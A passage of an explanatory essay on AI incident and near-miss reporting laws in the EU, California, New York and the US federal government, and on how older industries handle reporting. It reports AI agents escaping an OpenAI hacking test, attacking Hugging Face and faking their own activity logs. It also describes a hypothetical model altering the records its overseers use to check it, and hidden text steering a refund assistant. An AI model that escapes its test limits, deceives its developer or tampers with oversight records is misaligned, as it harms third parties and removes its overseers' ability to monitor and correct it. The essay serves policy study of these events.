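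A supplier with 400 shops can learn even more, because a near miss at one shop is a warning to every other shop that uses the same model and settings. The airline that kept its warning to itself could have helped TWA in much the same way. The supplier can also keep each near miss as a test case and run all of them on every new model before any customer uses it. These tests can catch old faults that come back, but they won't reveal faults nobody has seen.

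## Who should be told of near misses, and by what duty

A company can learn from another's near miss only if someone tells it, and few laws require anyone to. Most existing reporting duties apply only after someone has been harmed, and mainly to developers of the most powerful models. The headphone shop could log a hundred near misses a month without having to report them under any of these duties.

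Some researchers want lawmakers to extend these duties to near misses. Others prefer voluntary, confidential channels, because people may be more candid when nobody can use a report against them. The argument became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into another company's systems and California officials said their new reporting law did not apply.

### What triggers a report today

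According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025. China's requires companies to report "illegal content", which is very different from a safety incident. New York and Illinois have since passed laws too. The table compares two of these laws with a bill in the US Congress and the US agencies' voluntary practices.

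| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered only in some cases where a model deceives its developer |
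| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A critical safety incident, defined more broadly than in California | 72 hours | Some covered |
| US agencies' practices, October 2026 | A control incident or control near-miss | None, because sharing is voluntary | Covered |

The EU's reporting deadlines vary with the harm, so a company must know what happened to the people affected before it can be sure how long it has to report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the triggers in several reporting rules and tested their own scheme on ten AI incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They found that the EU's rules almost always require a report only after harm has occurred, so a company usually owes none when a barrier has stopped the harm.

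Developers of general-purpose models can also sign an EU code of practice, which Gomez and colleagues say puts the Act's reporting rules into practice. Signatories agree to manage large-scale risks, partly by reporting incidents. The code lists four areas of high risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model.

SB 53 also mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred. A developer must report if someone steals or alters a model's *weights* (the numbers it learns in training), or if the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result. It must also report if a catastrophic risk causes harm. As Gomez and colleagues explain, "catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A cyber breach that left some of 10,000 users with documented psychological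 harm would fall well short of that threshold.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the report need only give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model (one of the most capable). The state would learn very little from this about which barriers failed. LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. Illinois does require an annual independent audit.

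New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the one trigger that requires no harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the act required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion of damage.

The US agencies go furthest on near misses, but they can't compel companies to report them. According to National Law Review, the agencies ask companies to make their mandatory reports first, then voluntarily share information about control incidents and control near-misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. They also want companies to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if that party was not the agent's final target. National Law Review expects these practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, so a company that ignores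 them may still have to defend that decision in court.

### Why a deceptive model is reportable before any harm

SB 53 requires a report when a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The requirement applies only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

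Suppose a developer discovers that its model has been altering the records staff use to check its work. Staff restore the records and shut the model down before it does anything else. Nobody outside the company has been harmed, but the developer may have to report this to California within 15 days, depending on how it judges the risk. Much like the boundary-based definition, the clause focuses on the deception itself. It may also cover a failed attempt, because it refers to a model using deception to subvert controls and does not clearly require the deception to succeed.

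Gomez and colleagues give a good reason for making some events reportable this early. A developer may see its model do something dangerous but never see the harm, because it happens somewhere else. They would require a report before harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. Countries already notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads.

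The smallpox rule also shows that such a trigger has to be narrow. It works because smallpox is rare and any case is alarming. A rule that made countries report every fever would be useless, and most near misses at a shop are, like fevers, common and rarely alarming.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would widen the early triggers. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a commentary on the bill, lists three that require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control over a model. Loss of control would be reportable even if nobody showed that it had increased catastrophic risk.

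### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had made them less likely to refuse such work and meant to confine them to a test environment. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and that about 700 joined the attack.

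The agents compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face detected, contained and publicly disclosed the intrusion. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI announced the following week that its own models had been responsible. The public therefore heard about the attack first from the victim.

The breach was an incident rather than a near miss under both the outcome-based definition and the broad one, because the agents reached a third party's systems, which OpenAI presumably would have ruled out. It also looks like a control incident, since OpenAI had told the models to do well on a hacking test but had not told them to hack Hugging Face. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI researcher quoted by Common Dreams, objects to calling the models "rogue", because they were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them.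 Her point usefully corrects some of the headlines, but the agents still went beyond the test's limits.

California nevertheless received no mandatory report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

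Most of the law's triggers did not apply, because nobody died or was hurt and no account suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to rule out, because the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local says the law covers incidents outside an evaluation, but the clause excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Deciding whether the faked logs showed a materially increased catastrophic risk takes judgement, and the officials quoted did not explain theirs.

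OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the breach. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, whose full title ends with the qualification "If We're Lucky", contrasts this with the apparent weakness of the US state laws. The notification doesn't show that EU law required one. OpenAI had already made the breach public or was about to, so it may have had little to lose by telling the regulator.

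SB 53's threshold excluded the best-documented case officials had for learning how agents escape. The law's defenders could say that it isn't meant to cover a low-harm breach at a private company. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. That bill would also have required outside audits.

### What GovAI wants to change

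*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, uses the breach to argue for stronger duties. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the more serious cases, including serious near misses, and for rules on what data developers must preserve.

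The breach supports some of these proposals better than others. Adding near misses to SB 53 would not by itself have led to a report, because the breach did too little harm to meet the law's threshold and possibly happened in a setting the law doesn't cover. California would also have needed to lower the harm threshold or explicitly cover internal tests.

A duty to report near misses might have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, about two months earlier. If that activity was a smaller version of the same failure, a report could have prompted somebody to ask questions in time. Nobody outside OpenAI has established that it was, partly because the company limited the later investigation. METR and Redwood Research, the two research organisations that OpenAI allowed in, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June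 to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

This case strongly supports GovAI's call for independent investigation. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving outsiders access, but it chose which questions they could ask. The EU's rules would not have changed that, because they don't require an outside investigation. They also don't make developers routinely share lessons with competitors.

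### Would regulators drown in reports?

The shop recorded 23 near misses in September. If all 400 shops that rent the assistant recorded them at the same rate, the total would be 9,200 a month, or about 110,000 a year. Spending ten minutes on each would take officials some 18,400 hours a year, which is full-time work for about ten people. Most of the reports would describe the same kind of event, a permission check rejecting a refund.

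GovAI's proposals concern developers of advanced models, not shops, but *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* raises a similar worry about those developers. It interprets the bill as requiring a federal report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment, and argues that no networked environment is fully secure. A developer that tests its models hard could then owe far more reports than one that barely tests them, which would punish the more thorough company.

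Regulators can limit the number of reports by asking for near misses that others can learn from. Under the scheme devised by Gomez and colleagues, a narrowly averted incident gets an "alert" if it revealed a kind of failure that could affect other systems or countries. An alert calls for sharing information but not for an international response. One case that received an alert in their test involved a platform for AI agents that had exposed its database. Little harm resulted, but it could have been much worse if somebody had exploited the flaw.

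Their scheme discarded an alleged ricin plot that they had labelled a near miss. Even people who want to catch near misses can write a rule that excludes a frightening one. They chose the ten cases and applied the criteria themselves, so it is unclear whether different officials would reach the same answers.

Another remedy is to combine reports that share a cause. EU rules already make banks and other financial companies do this for computer failures. The refund assistant's supplier could sort its 110,000 near misses by cause and perhaps find a dozen faults worth reporting.

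The burden on the company depends on what the report must contain. Within 72 hours, a developer can report that a model has left its test environment but probably can't explain why, so a law that demanded a full explanation by then would encourage guesswork. A short early notice followed by a longer account would ease the pressure to guess. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) suggest building shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper in New York, where they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

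### Candour and liability

A useful near-miss report describes what failed, when staff noticed and what they had known beforehand. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Suppose the shop records six near misses in June caused by its outdated refund policy and doesn't replace the policy. In August the assistant misleads a customer, who sues. The June entries would help her show that the shop already knew about the problem.

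National Law Review notes that the US agencies' practices don't address *privilege*, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court. It recommends having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve that protection. This is sensible advice for a company, but keeping findings privileged leaves other companies with fewer to learn from.

Confidentiality solves only part of the problem. Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* explains that SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so journalists and competitors can't get them that way. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the state may share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government. The Attorney General, who enforces the law's penalties, may be the one sharing them. The exemption therefore does little for a developer that worries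 more about officials than about the press.

A *safe harbour* gives legal protection to companies that report under agreed conditions. GovAI wants governments to pilot one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also favours protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith, so a developer that joined and then reported nothing would lose its deposit.

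Lawmakers could limit a safe harbour to the report and leave the event itself open to legal action, so that a careless company couldn't escape the consequences of a failure by reporting it. A customer in Jake Moffatt's position would still have his screenshot, bookings and emails, and could bring the same claim against the airline, but he couldn't use the airline's own report to support it.

This bargain is easier to justify for near misses than for incidents. Nobody has suffered a loss, so protecting the report takes little away from victims. But if a company reports a near miss, makes no serious attempt to fix the fault, and the same fault later hurts someone, a fair rule might withdraw the protection.

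### How nine older industries divide the job

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. It separates the aim of learning how to prevent the next failure from that of holding somebody responsible for the last one. Few reporting systems try to do both, because learning depends on candid reports and the threat of a fine makes people less candid.

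Most of these industries use several systems instead. Regulators usually run the mandatory ones for companies and can act on the reports they receive. Agencies without the power to punish tend to run schemes meant for learning. The comparison treats NASA's confidential aviation scheme as the best example of a voluntary system, partly because NASA does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. Regulators may also have a reason not to seek out incident reports, since receiving many can make them look ineffective.

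A separate body with no power to regulate can also investigate, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does for accidents. It lets outside experts and interested parties take part, and they have an incentive to cooperate because they gain access to the findings. Gomez and colleagues mention that international aviation rules also require countries to investigate near misses without assigning blame. A duty to investigate near misses can therefore coexist with protection for the people involved.

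The industries also collect reports from more than one source. The US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Most reports in the study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added details to another 7%, according to the full version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. With AI assistants, the developer may know which model failed, while only the shop or its customer knows what happened next.

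The comparison is more useful for designing a reporting system than for proving that one works, because it selected industries with well-established reporting and described their common practice without measuring how many accidents each design prevented. It still suggests that lawmakers can combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Researchers at CSET also propose a hybrid, with a legal duty to report certain incidents and a voluntary route for others.

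### Incidents that companies keep to themselves

A voluntary scheme cannot make an unwilling company take part. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), OpenAI said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

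That may have been an honest judgement, but the company making it had the most to lose from disclosure and used its own idea of what counted. OpenAI has since released criteria for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports, the earliest about a case from October 2025. It describes the reports as an initial set and warns that they can't show how often its models misbehave. The reports are welcome, but outsiders still can't tell what OpenAI left out.

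IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes the security company Manifold's ledger of 59 public cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Unlike California's 15-day limit, this includes time before the company noticed anything. Only 24% of the cases came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. The ledger can't include incidents that remain secret, so these figures probably make the industry look more open than it is.

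The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI privately share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A near miss could fall into any of these categories, but it is unclear how the companies use the agreement, and a shop that rents one of their models gets no obvious benefit from it.

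A legal duty to report would make deliberate silence riskier, but companies still couldn't report what they had failed to notice. Anthropic, for instance, did not detect its model's false murder tip until late September. If it had been required to report within 15 days of discovery, it could have complied by telling the police in early October. A rule that only sets such a deadline gives companies little reason to look harder for incidents.

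In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The reports are confidential, which makes it harder for the public to check. The state could publish the number of reports it receives each year and their broad causes without exposing any company.

Investors are another possible audience. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls on the US securities regulator to explain which AI incidents are important enough for companies to disclose under existing rules. Its examples include systematic model failures and errors that force a company to compensate many customers. This would put some serious failures on the public record, but it suits near misses poorly. A blocked refund will almost never matter to a shareholder, and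 many AI developers and most small shops have no public shareholders.

### What the White House is planning

In October 2026 the federal government began building its own reporting process. President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed its models' unintended actions on outside websites, the task force said companies had to report incidents and repair the damage. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Axios, says the task force called this a national-security duty rather than a voluntary step. The article mentions no compliance checks or penalties.

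At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for telling the government about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer says the task force is looking at a wider range of events, including jailbreaks, than the agencies' practices cover. The task force has not said publicly whether companies would have to report near misses.

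MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, does not want to rely on companies' own accounts. He suggested that independent auditors might report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify and enforce. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This seems to conflict with the earlier claim that reporting was already a duty.

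The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to send its recommendations to the president. In early November, Hoefer described the government as still building the system. NIST plans separate work on how companies should share information about AI incidents, but its road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

Who receives a report may matter as much as what triggers it. Clayton describes the government as "the cop on the beat", but also asks companies for candid conversations. Experience in aviation suggests that people will say more about near misses to an agency that can't punish them. The task force could send reports of serious incidents to officials with enforcement powers and reports of near misses to NIST, which is already a recipient under the voluntary practices. The other recipient is the National Security Agency, and some companies may be less comfortable reporting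 to it.

### Whom the shop should tell

None of these proposals would require the headphone shop to report a rejected refund to a government, which would probably have little use for the report. The shop and the model's supplier can use the information to fix the fault. If the cause is the shop's old policy document, its staff can replace it. If the model misreads dates, only the supplier can fix that for everyone.

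| Event | Whom to tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| The check stops a refund based on the shop's old policy | The employee who maintains the assistant's documents | The same day |
| The check stops a refund because the model misread a date | The supplier | Within a week |
| Hidden text makes the model draft a refund, and the check stops it | The supplier and the payment provider | The same day |
| A customer receives another customer's address | Both customers, the supplier, and a regulator if privacy law requires it | As soon as staff know |

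The customer whose refund request was rejected needs to know the decision, but not that the model first drafted an approval. If a filter kept a customer's address private, that customer has nothing to act on either. Once an error reaches someone, the shop should tell them about it even if they seem unharmed, because they may know of consequences the shop can't see.

The contract between the shop and its supplier can create most of the duty that the law leaves out. It could require the shop to report near misses that involve the model to the supplier, with customers' names removed, and to include the model version in use and the barrier that worked. The supplier would then have to warn the other 399 shops if the fault could affect them. Investigators may later want the full conversation, so the shop can keep the original under restricted access and send it only if the supplier shows a need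 for it.

The supplier should also promise not to raise a shop's fees or end its contract because the shop reported too many near misses. Otherwise the easiest way for a shop to improve its standing would be to stop checking its logs.
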